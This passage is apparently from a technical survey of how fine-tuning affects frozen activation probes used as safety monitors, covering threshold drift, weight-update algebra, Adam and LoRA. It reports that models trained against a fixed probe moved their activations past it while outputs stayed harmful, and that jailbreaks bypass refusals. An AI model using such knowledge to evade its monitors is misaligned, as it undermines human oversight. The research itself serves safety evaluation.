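In the earlier example of round clouds with an AUC of 0.90, a threshold halfway between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts flags 18% of the safe prompts and 82% of the unsafe ones. If fine-tuning moves every activation by the same vector, and this raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUC is still 0.90, but the old threshold now flags 54% of safe prompts and 97% of unsafe ones.

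The same shift increases false positives by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. It would triple them at the midpoint, but increase them ninefold, from 1% to 9% of safe prompts, at a stricter threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes across versions of published models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the largest of their 18 headline cases, going from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Scores can also shift downward, so that the probe misses more harmful prompts. Between two releases of the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that the old threshold caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell by only 0.004.

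A uniform shift doesn't fully account for such changes, because fine-tuning can also spread the scores out or squeeze them together. Shire and Kim took each benign score $s$ from before the update and replaced it with

$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those after it. They then counted how many of the new values exceeded the threshold. In a test set of 63 cases, the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22. The formula reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of these, and a shift without the stretching in only 9. This explains the change after the fact and doesn't forecast it, since $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ come from the updated model.

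A shift almost at right angles to $w$ can still raise a probe's false-positive rate if it is long enough. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on several datasets and measured how far the average benign prompt moved at one layer, with each coordinate in units of its standard deviation. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the shift was 51 units long and 88° away from $w$. Its component along $w$ was about 2 units, and the false-positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the shift was 29 units long, but its component along $w$ was less than 0.1 units, and the worst rate was 1.6 times the target. Each dataset had only one training run, so the contrast illustrates the geometry but is weak evidence for a general rule about safety training.

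Training can also produce this kind of shift because the shift lets the model evade the probe. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* used a fixed probe as a training signal to make models safer. It reports that activations moved across the probe's boundary, but the outputs stayed largely harmful and a linear probe could still read harmfulness from the activations.

A shifted threshold is fairly easy to fix. When Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the updated models and set a new threshold, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine cases they tried. In the Mistral example, though, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a small fall can hide a larger loss at the strict thresholds that filters use.

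### When the old probe holds but a new one would be much better

Suppose fine-tuning doubles the separation between the round clouds and rotates them by 60° about their midpoint. Since $\cos 60° = \tfrac12$, the separation along the old probe's direction is still 1.81. The old probe's AUC is still 0.90, and its midpoint threshold still flags 18% of safe prompts. A probe trained on the new model would have a separation of 3.62 and an AUC of 0.995. An auditor who compared only the old probe's results before and after fine-tuning would see no reason to replace it.

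If fine-tuning erases the difference between the classes, the old probe and a new one trained on the fine-tuned model will both perform at chance. A small gap between their scores is therefore reassuring only if the new probe separates the classes.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, distinguish between a property's recoverability by a newly fitted probe and its accessibility to a fixed observer. In their experiments on vision models, the two could develop differently during training. Comparing the two helps to diagnose a failing probe. When Duan retrained probes in 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the old ones had lost, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

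Refitting a probe after fine-tuning may not fully restore its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The base model's probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting would have recovered only about half of the loss.

A new probe is not always the right standard for judging an old one, however. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the prompts changed rather than the weights. An old truth probe and a newly fitted one both scored 1.000 in validation, on trials where the model dealt with an ally. On trials with a rival, whom the model often deceived, the old probe had an AUC of 0.986. The new probe's AUC was 0.080, which means it ranked about 92% of true-false pairs in the wrong order. When a model is honest, what it says matches the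 truth, so training data from honest trials can't determine which of the two a probe learns.

### When the scores hold but the model no longer uses the property

Suppose a probe detects harmful requests from the activations at layer 14, and fine-tuning changes only the layers above it. The activations at layer 14 stay the same for any given input, so the probe's scores don't change, and retraining it on the same data would produce the same probe. But the later layers may no longer use this information, and a model that used to refuse harmful requests may now answer them.

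*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) similarly reports that after fine-tuning had damaged the models' safety, a probe from the undamaged model still separated harmful from benign prompts, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94. A classifier given only the text reached 0.81, so the lower figures are weak evidence that the probe was reading anything more than the words.

Even in a single model, a property can be present without affecting the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one task, a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had picked the wrong one.

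To find out what the model uses, an auditor has to change its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. An auditor would have to repeat this kind of experiment after fine-tuning to know whether the probe's features still matter to the model.

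### The argument for reuse, step by step

The usual argument for reusing a probe is that fine-tuning moves activations only a little, so the direction that separates the classes stays the same, and therefore the probe's scores stay the same and mean what they meant before. Tsatsos's "preserved-representation assumption" is narrower. It requires only that the base model's classifier still separates the classes in the successor, which is a claim about ranking.

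**Fine-tuning moves activations only a little.** Checking this assumption requires measuring the activations, because they can change while behaviour stays the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations related by an invertible linear map plus an offset. The theorem doesn't require that map to be close to the identity. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the second coordinate of the final layer and halving the output weights applied to it would leave every output the same, but the old probe $(1,\,2)$ would misrank one pair in 56 instead of one in 1,900. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would do this, but an auditor can't rule it out by testing behaviour.

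**A small movement preserves the separating direction only if it is small compared with the distance between the classes.** That distance may itself be tiny compared with the activations. Suppose activations have length 100 and the class averages are 1.8 apart. If every unsafe prompt moves 1.8 units towards the safe ones, at right angles to its own activation vector, the two averages coincide and a linear probe can no longer separate the classes. Each moved activation still has a cosine of 0.9998 with the original. Tsatsos measured cosines at least this high in some models trained with reinforcement learning, and the probes' AUC barely changed there, so a cosine this high is compatible with a probe that still works and with one that fails.

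Preserving a direction preserves the probe's scores only if the positions of the classes and the noise around them also stay the same. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the class averages stay fixed but the correlation between the two coordinates' noise changes from negative to positive, so that the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ go from $-0.30$ to $+0.30$. The mean difference has not rotated, but the old probe's AUC falls from 0.9995 to 0.90, because adding twice the second coordinate now amplifies the noise instead of cancelling it. A new probe would point along $(1,\,-2)$ and reach 0.9995 again.

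Overall similarity measures can also miss a change in position. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are, subtracts each set's average activation before comparing them, so a uniform shift does not affect it. Shire and Kim found a CKA of at least 0.993 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer they evaluated, but false positives at the old threshold roughly tripled.

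If a probe still holds after fine-tuning, its preserved scores mean what they meant before. This requires that the probe measured the named property in the first place and that fine-tuning did not give the direction a second meaning. Wang, Wei and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. Such a probe might score just as well after fine-tuning and still not detect harm. Fine-tuning could add a second meaning if, for example, a developer trained a model to refuse all medical questions and the training wrote a "refuse this" signal along the direction the probe reads. Scores on a test set without medical questions would not change, but in use the probe would flag harmless questions about aspirin.

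Fine-tuning can also change how a probe's score relates to the answers users see. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) tested probes trained to predict a base model's answers on the activations of the instruction-tuned model. The probes could often predict the answers that the tuned model gave when a jailbreak bypassed its refusals. Without the jailbreak, the model would refuse, and the same scores would predict an answer that the user never sees.

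## What a training step writes into a weight matrix

Each training token adds one term to a weight update. Under plain gradient descent, that term depends only on the activation that entered the matrix and the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. These two quantities are enough to work out when a training step changes a probe's score.

### The update of a single layer

Take a matrix $W$ that receives an activation $x$ and adds its output $y = Wx$ to the residual stream, where a probe reads it. For every training token, backpropagation (the standard method for computing gradients, which works backwards from the loss through the layers) yields an error vector $\delta$. Entry $a$ of $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if entry $a$ of $y$ rose. If we change $W$ by a small matrix $E$, the output changes by $Ex$ and the loss by

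$$\delta\cdot(Ex) = \sum_{a,b}\delta_a x_b E_{ab}.$$

The gradient for the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is therefore $\delta_a x_b$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $\delta x^\top$. Gradient descent subtracts this, times a learning rate $\eta$, for every training token $i$:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top.$$

Each term has rank one, as *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) points out, and is aligned with the incoming activation. It responds to the input's component along $x_i$ and adds a multiple of $-\delta_i$ to the output. The total weight change from fine-tuning is the sum of such terms from every step, as Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) derive in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*.

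On a new input $x'$, the update changes the output by $\Delta W x' = -\eta\sum_i (x_i\cdot x')\,\delta_i$, and the probe's score changes by

$$\Delta s = -\eta\sum_i (w\cdot\delta_i)(x_i\cdot x').$$

Suppose there is one training token with $x = (1,\,0)$ and $\delta = (0.1,\,-1,\,0)$, and the learning rate is 0.5. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.05 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the new input $x' = (0.8,\,0.6)$, the output moves by $(-0.04,\,0.40,\,0)$, a distance of about 0.40. The score from a probe with $w = (1,\,0,\,0)$ falls by only 0.04. The output for the input $(0,\,1)$, which is at right angles to the training input, does not change.

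In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this dependence on the input to investigate what a LoRA adapter for an image generator had learned, without its training data. Before generating any images, they ranked candidate prompts by their overlap with the update's strongest input directions. Prompts with a larger overlap were substantially more likely to bring out the hidden concept.

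Because an update aligns with its training inputs, it affects similar inputs far more than a random matrix with entries of the same size would. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), the output of a random matrix grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the output of an update grows with the width itself. At a width of 4,096, the two differ by a factor of about 64.

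The other factor in the formula, $w\cdot\delta_i$, is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes as the layer's output is pushed along $w$. So if pushing along $w$ doesn't affect the training task, gradient descent writes nothing along $w$. In Xun's Pythia models, pushes along the probe's direction mostly changed the answers no more than random pushes did. If small pushes behave like the larger ones Xun tried, training on such a task would write about as little along $w$ as along a random direction.

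The formula also suggests why thresholds might fail more easily than rankings. Activations at one layer usually share a sizeable average $m$, so we can write $x' = m + z$. The part of $\Delta s$ that comes from $m$ shifts all scores equally, and only the part that comes from $z$ can reorder prompts.

### The route through later layers

So far the probe has read the stream directly after the changed matrix. If it reads a later layer, the change in the activation first passes through other matrices. When a matrix's weights and its input both change, its output changes by

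$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = \Delta W\,x + W\,\Delta x + \Delta W\,\Delta x.$$

The first term is the direct effect, which the outer-product formula describes. The second is an indirect effect that arises when the old weights act on an altered input, and it can be large even where $\Delta W$ is zero.

In the example, suppose the next layer adds twice the stream's second coordinate to the first, and training leaves that layer's matrix unchanged. The earlier update moved the stream by $(-0.04,\,0.40,\,0)$, so the later layer now adds an extra 0.80 to the first coordinate. The probe's score after that layer rises by 0.76, whereas through the direct route alone it would have fallen by 0.04. If training had also raised the later gain from 2 to 2.5, the change in gain times the change in the second coordinate would add another 0.20, as well as the direct effect of the new gain on the old activation.

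Some matrices can reach the probe only indirectly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) writes the fine-tuned output of an MLP as

$$y = (W_2+\Delta W_2)\,\phi\big((W_1+\Delta W_1)h\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the non-linear step. The first matrix, $W_1$, never writes to the residual stream. Its update changes which hidden units fire and how strongly, and $W_2$ turns that into a change along $W_2$'s own write directions. A check of whether $\Delta W$ "writes along $w$" therefore makes sense only for the matrices that add to the stream, and it misses everything that happens in the others.

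For the same reason, blocking writes along $w$ does not necessarily keep the score from changing. If we delete the first row of $\Delta W$ in the example, the update writes nothing along $w$, but the stream still moves by $(0,\,0.40,\,0)$ and the final score rises by 0.80, slightly more than without the block.

*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026) reports a small experiment consistent with this. A penalty during fine-tuning limited how much the update wrote along the directions of concepts that the model was supposed to retain. The writes shrank, but the concepts' measured strength in the activations still drifted. One possible explanation is that the update affected the concepts through indirect routes. Another is that the penalty used a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions, along which the decoder writes a concept back into the activation, while the encoder may read the concept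 along different directions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also found that blocking writes along a subspace left a model's behaviour unchanged.

### The gradient of the probe's score

A better test compares the update with the gradient of the score itself. Let $g$ be the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the output of a matrix $W$, taking all later layers into account. The derivation for the loss applies here too, so the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is another outer product:

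$$\nabla_W s = g\,x'^\top, \qquad \Delta s \approx \sum_W \langle \nabla_W s,\, \Delta W\rangle = \sum_W g\cdot(\Delta W x').$$

The brackets mean we multiply matching entries of the two matrices and add the results. The sum runs over every matrix below the probe. For a prompt with many tokens, each matrix's gradient is also a sum over tokens.

In the example, $g = (1,\,2,\,0)$. The 1 is the probe's own weight on the first coordinate, and the 2 comes from the later layer. With $x' = (0.8,\,0.6)$,

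$$\nabla_W s = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 1.6 & 1.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \langle \nabla_W s, \Delta W\rangle = 0.8\times(-0.05) + 1.6\times 0.5 = 0.76,$$

which is the full change in the score. Blocking writes along $g$ instead of $w$ would have protected the probe. In a real transformer, however, the non-linear steps make $g$ vary from one prompt to the next, so there is no single direction to block.

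The pieces of this method already exist. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses the score along a fixed direction to trace a model's traits back to training examples. At the probe's own layer, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is the direction for every input, so the input matters only through how the activations depend on the weights. Nadaf gives the formula for a persona direction, calls it the "functional pullback", and estimates that it needs one backward pass per prompt, but did not compute it. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the same inner product with the gradient of a dataset's loss, layer by layer. A negative value means that, to first order, the update lowers the loss on that dataset. Replacing the loss with a probe's score turns this into a test of the probe.

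If the auditor wants to protect the false-positive rate, the natural score to use is the average score of safe prompts. If the auditor wants to protect the AUC, it is the gap between the average scores of unsafe and safe prompts.

The formula is a linear approximation, so it fails for large updates. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested such an approximation on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For 100 factual prompts, the experiment moved the weights of layer 10 a fixed distance along the gradient of the correct answer's logit (the model's score for that answer before conversion to a probability). Predicted and actual changes agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.99 at distances of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, but the approximation broke down at a distance of 0.1.

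An auditor who has the fine-tuned model can measure exactly how much the scores changed by running it and the original model on the same prompts. The gradient approximation is more useful for finding out which matrices caused the change, or for estimating the change before training has finished.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

A fine-tuning update can overlap with the probe direction $w$ more than chance would predict even when 99.9% of its squared length is perpendicular to $w$. The squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction, each is $1/d$ on average. In Llama-3.1-8B that is 1/4,096, or 0.024%, and a typical random direction is about 89° from $w$. The 0.1% of the update's squared length that lies along $w$ is about four times that average.

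This baseline helps to interpret the shifts in the average benign activation that Shire and Kim measured in two LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, which also has 4,096 dimensions. Training on the safety dataset produced a shift of 51 units, with a component of about 2 units along $w$. A random shift of that length would typically have a component of 0.8 units, and only one to three random directions in a hundred would reach 2. Training on the general instruction dataset produced a shift of 29 units, with a component below 0.1 units, compared with about 0.45 for a typical random shift. So the safety run moved activations along $w$ more than expected by chance, and the general instruction run shows no sign of this.

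For a subspace with $k$ dimensions, the chance share is $k/d$. In one of Nadaf's fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 17.1% of the update's squared length on the output side lay in an eight-dimensional subspace that Nadaf had built from the updates of three other fine-tunes. The model's stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the chance share is 8/5,120, or 0.16%. The measured share was about a hundred times larger, but 83% of the squared length was still outside the subspace.

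The chance share can also be large. A rank-16 adapter can write along 16 directions per matrix. With two writing matrices in each of 32 layers, it can write along as many as 1,024 directions, a quarter of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. If they were random, about a quarter of the squared length of any probe's $w$ would lie in their span.

The same reasoning applies to the gradient test, but the dimension is now the number of trained weights, $P$. The cosine between a random update and a fixed gradient averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt P$. Nadaf checked this with the gradient of a different score, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. A vector of random signs had an average cosine of 0.000003 with this gradient, which is consistent with there being roughly ten billion weights.

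However, exceeding this random baseline proves very little. The first training step on insecure code, which can make models misaligned on unrelated questions, had an average cosine of 0.019 with the same gradient, thousands of times the random level. But a first step on harmless chat data reached 0.024, and one on the insecure-code data with answers shuffled among the prompts reached 0.032. Nadaf did not establish why all of these were so high. Part of the reason may be that the inner product of the outer products $\delta x^\top$ and $g x'^\top$ is $(\delta\cdot g)(x\cdot x')$, and $x\cdot x'$ tends to be positive for any two pieces of real text.

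A convincing null therefore has to resemble the fine-tune in question. To show that safety training specifically targets a probe's direction, one could compare safety training with training on harmless data for the same number of steps, and compare the probe with others trained on shuffled labels. The analysis itself can also create overlap. When Nadaf tested whether three fine-tunes had shifted activations in the same direction, random adapters put through the same procedure gave a similarity of 0.11, while the theoretical chance level was 0.014.

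### What Adam changes

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. At the first step both averages come from a single gradient $G$, so the division cancels its size and leaves only its sign, as Nadaf notes:

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G).$$

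When an update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. For a single training token, $\mathrm{sign}(\delta x^\top) = \mathrm{sign}(\delta)\,\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top$, so the update writes along the signs of the errors. In the example, $\delta = (0.1,\,-1,\,0)$ becomes $(1,\,-1,\,0)$, so the small error along $w$ counts as much as the large one. With the learning rate chosen so that the activation for $x'$ again moves by 0.40, the direct change in the score is $-0.28$ instead of $-0.04$.

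The example exaggerates the effect because one of its errors is ten times the other. If the entries of $\delta$ followed a Gaussian distribution, the sign vector would have a cosine of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with $\delta$, an angle of 37°. Errors concentrated in a few entries would give a larger angle.

Adam also distorts which inputs the update affects. Taking signs turns the training input $(1,\,0.1)$ into $(1,\,1)$. The input $(-0.1,\,1)$ is at right angles to the original, but its dot product with $(1,\,1)$ is 0.9, so the update changes the matrix's output for that input. Signs also depend on the choice of axes, so the rotation that Elhage and colleagues described would alter further training with Adam, even though it leaves a finished model's behaviour unchanged.

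This can undermine attempts to keep an update away from a probe. Suppose $w$ is proportional to $(1,\,2)$ and we remove the component along $w$ from the gradient before each step. The remainder points along $(2,\,-1)$. Adam's first step turns this into $(1,\,-1)$, which has 10% of its squared length along $w$. Nadaf recognised the problem and measured the leak in a LoRA run that projected the gradient away from the eight-dimensional subspace mentioned above. The share of the finished update inside the subspace was 0.08%, compared with 17.1% in the unconstrained run, so the projection worked in that run even though the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

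AdamW, a common variant of Adam, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This adds a negative multiple of $W$ to the update, which weakens all the matrix's existing mappings from input directions to output directions, regardless of the training data.

Adam's steps don't shrink when gradients do, so they can also quickly move the weights outside the range where the linear approximation holds. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the first step moves a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix a distance of about 0.04. In the Qwen3 experiment, the approximation broke down at 0.1, but the two distances aren't directly comparable because that movement followed the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the approximation holds over hundreds of steps.

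### What LoRA changes

LoRA trains the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ instead of $W$. With the scaling constant $c$, the update is $\Delta W = cBA$, and by the chain rule the gradients are $cB^\top G$ for $A$ and $cGA^\top$ for $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, $A$ has no gradient at the first step and only $B$ moves. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, extend this to many small steps, during which $A$ stays close to its random starting value $A_0$:

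$$\Delta W \approx -\eta c^2 \sum_t G_t A_0^\top A_0.$$

Inserting the outer products for $G_t$ shows what this does to a new input:

$$\Delta W x' \approx -\eta c^2 \sum_i \delta_i\,(A_0x_i)\cdot(A_0x').$$

The update still writes along the errors, so LoRA has no built-in tendency to avoid $w$. But the change in a new input's output now depends on the input's overlap with the training inputs after $A_0$ has compressed each to $r$ numbers. Take a rank-one adapter with $A_0 = (0.8,\,0.6)$ and $c = 1$. The input $(0,\,1)$, whose output did not change under plain gradient descent, now has an overlap of $0.8\times0.6 = 0.48$ with the training input $(1,\,0)$, and its output moves by $(-0.024,\,0.24,\,0)$. For a random $A_0$ of rank 16, the overlap between two perpendicular inputs of equal length is typically $1/\sqrt{16}$, or a quarter, of the overlap between identical inputs, with a random sign.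 A low-rank adapter can therefore change the model's output on texts that have little to do with its training data.

Later in training, both matrices change, and a small step changes the update by $c(B\,\delta A + \delta B\,A)$, where $\delta A$ and $\delta B$ are the changes in the two matrices. The step can send inputs that $A$ already reads to new output directions, or send new inputs to output directions already in $B$, but it cannot connect a new input to a new output. *DT-LoRA* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the full gradient this excludes in 144 matrices of a model that labels image regions from text descriptions, fine-tuned with ten versions of LoRA. In every version, more than 85% of the gradient's squared length was excluded (85.7% for standard LoRA). Over 87% of the excluded part's squared length lay in a single input-to-output route per matrix.

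So a LoRA update can differ greatly from the full fine-tuning update on the same data, and a probe that still works after one may not work after the other. The percentages come from a vision-language model, and the excluded part may be unrelated to a given probe.

### How stable the layer inputs are

In the outer-product formula for a whole fine-tune, each $x_i$ is the activation at its training step. To predict an update from the base model, one has to use the base model's activations instead, which works only if activations stay roughly the same during training.

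Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, prove a bound on this drift for gradient descent. Between two steps, the input to a layer moves at most

$$C\,\mathcal{G}\sum_t \eta_t,$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the earlier layers can amplify a change, $\mathcal{G}$ limits the size of the gradient, and the sum adds up the learning rates of the steps in between. Small learning rates and short training therefore keep the inputs stable. If the inputs are stable, each row of a finished update is approximately a weighted sum of the layer's training inputs, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate.

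Cheng and colleagues then measured the drift in a fine-tuned image model, ViT-B/32, as one minus the cosine between old and new inputs. It was below 0.4 in most layers, which they describe as highly consistent. Son and colleagues checked a closely related model, ViT-B/16, every 100 steps on eight image tasks and also found values mostly below 0.4. That standard is generous, because a value of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 53°, at which the base model's activation is a poor substitute for the one that produced the update. Some language models may drift much less. In some of the models trained with reinforcement learning that Tsatsos measured, the cosines were at least 0.9998, so substituting the base model's activation would make almost no difference.

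The approximation has been good enough for some practical purposes. Cheng and colleagues merge several fine-tuned models by treating the rows of each update as stand-ins for its training inputs, and they report an average improvement of 10.9% over earlier methods that use no data. Son and colleagues transferred updates from one ViT-B/16 to another with different pretraining, using one rotation fitted to the layer inputs and another to the errors. Across eight tasks, the receiving model's average accuracy was 62% without any update, 61% with updates transferred using only the input rotation, 70% using only the error rotation, and 80% using both. Both factors of the outer product evidently matter, even though these fine-tunes used AdamW, for which the formula is not exact. Fine-tuning the receiving model directly gave 93%.

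## Where finished weight updates lie relative to the original weights

The outer-product formula needs the training inputs and errors, which an auditor rarely has. The checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning are easier to get, so most measurements of finished updates compare $\Delta W$ with the original matrix to see whether fine-tuning changes the directions that the matrix amplifies most or other directions. This is indirect evidence about a probe, because the probe's direction $w$ need not be one of the matrix's principal directions.

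### Weak directions and new ones

Hu and colleagues compared weight updates with the original weights when they introduced LoRA in 2021. They trained updates of rank 4 and rank 64 for a query matrix $W$ in the middle of GPT-3 (query matrices help decide which tokens the model attends to). From each update they took the main output directions $U$ and input directions $V$. The Frobenius norm of $U^\top W V$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how strongly the original matrix already connected those inputs to those outputs. The norm of $W$ itself is 61.95.

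| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Size of $W$ along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Size of $W$ along its own principal directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Size of $W$ along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The original weight matrix had only a small component along the update's directions, though a larger one than along random directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. For rank 4, they calculated an amplification factor of 21.5 by dividing the norm of the update (6.91) by the norm of the original matrix projected onto the update's directions (0.32).

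The evidence that the update builds on existing features is the comparison of 0.32 with 0.02, not the size of this factor. An update of the same size along random directions would have a factor of over 300, because $W$ has almost no effect along those directions. At rank 64 the factor is only about 1.9.

Training can turn a weak direction into a fairly strong one. If the rank-4 update is equally strong in its four directions, it has a gain of about 3.5 in each. That is slightly below the typical gain of about 4 for the original matrix's 5th to 64th strongest directions, out of 12,288.

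Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below some threshold. LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA on code or maths had intruders among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in their matrices, at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with the threshold as high as 0.6. An intruder can still lie in the space that the original singular vectors span, because an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

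Intruder dimensions cause some forgetting. In one maths model, Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength, which removed a third of the forgetting from fine-tuning and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original routes of similar strength made forgetting worse. But after training on a single task, the LoRA models usually forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones, so a model with intruders can behave more like its base model than one without.

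### Rescaled routes, remixed routes and the rest

Each fine-tuned matrix has its own singular vectors, which makes them awkward to compare across models. Qi and colleagues instead use the original matrix's singular vectors as fixed axes. If $W_0 = U_0\Sigma_0V_0^\top$, the update in these axes is

$$P = U_0^\top\, \Delta W\, V_0.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the extra output along $u_i$ that the matrix now writes for a unit input along $v_j$. The background section's two-by-two matrix has gains 10 and 5, and its two example updates become

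$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad P' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Diagonal entries rescale routes, as in $P$, and off-diagonal entries remix them, as in $P'$.

If the matrix is square, these two parts make up the whole update. Otherwise there may be a remainder,

$$\Delta W_{\text{null}} = \Delta W - U_0 P V_0^\top,$$

which uses directions that belong to no original route. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last matrix of the MLP takes 14,336 hidden units as input and has 4,096 outputs. It therefore reads only 4,096 of the possible 14,336 input directions, and the remainder lets it read the others. Its output directions already cover the whole residual stream, as do those of the attention block's square output matrix. So in the matrices that write to the stream, the remainder changes which inputs trigger an output, but it cannot add a write direction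 that the matrix lacked.

The three parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of $\Delta W$. Qi and colleagues measured each part's share of this total in 12 training chains, each starting from a base model with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The chains contain 29 training stages in total, including SFT, reinforcement learning and preference tuning.

The shares are less informative than they look, because random updates would give nearly the same ones. For the shapes of the seven matrices in each Llama-3-8B layer, random updates would put on average 52% of their squared size in the remainder. Qi and colleagues measured 50% after SFT and 51% after reinforcement learning. For OLMo-2-7B, random updates would give 27%, and the measured values were 26–27%. Qi and colleagues attribute the split between remixing and the remainder mostly to matrix shape.

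A random update would put at most about 0.02% into rescaling in these models, since only one in 4,096 entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix lies on the diagonal. The measured share was at most 1.1% in nine of 11 SFT updates and in 17 of 18 later-stage or reinforcement-learning updates. The two large exceptions were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 20%, and the SFT stage of Klear-Reasoner-8B, with 15%. Qi and colleagues found that large diagonal parts change all gains nearly uniformly. If the gains shrank, AdamW's gradual shrinking of all weights could explain the pattern.

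The profile of singular values hardly changed in any stage, and the cosine between the old and new lists was above 0.9999 throughout. This isn't surprising for most reinforcement-learning stages, because the update was less than 1% of the size of the weights. It is more informative for Klear-Reasoner's SFT stage, where the update reached 29% of the weights' size.

To find out which part matters for performance, Qi and colleagues rebuilt fine-tuned models without the rescaling part and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Of the 28 stages tested, 25 had improved the average score by at least one point. In 24 of these, the model without rescaling scored at most 4.3 points below the full model. For example, SFT raised MiMo-7B's score from 9.6 to 65.6, and the model scored 66.8 without rescaling. Seven of the 25 stages are weaker evidence, because their entire gain was under 4.3 points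 and undoing the stage completely would also have kept the score within that margin.

The exception was the distillation from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The distilled model's score fell from 49.2 to 28.9, below the base model's 31.3. The altered model often repeated the same reasoning, and it wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer, up from 46.

The diagonal, or rescaling, is usually a very small part of the update, so removing almost anything of that size should have little effect. Qi and colleagues checked this by removing random parts of equal size from the two updates with large diagonals. For Klear-Reasoner, removing the rescaling lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. For the DeepSeek distillation, the drops were 20.3 and 5.0 points. Only the Klear-Reasoner result supports the claim that rescaling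 is unusually unimportant for its size, and the DeepSeek result contradicts it. In the remaining stages, the effects of both removals were within the noise.

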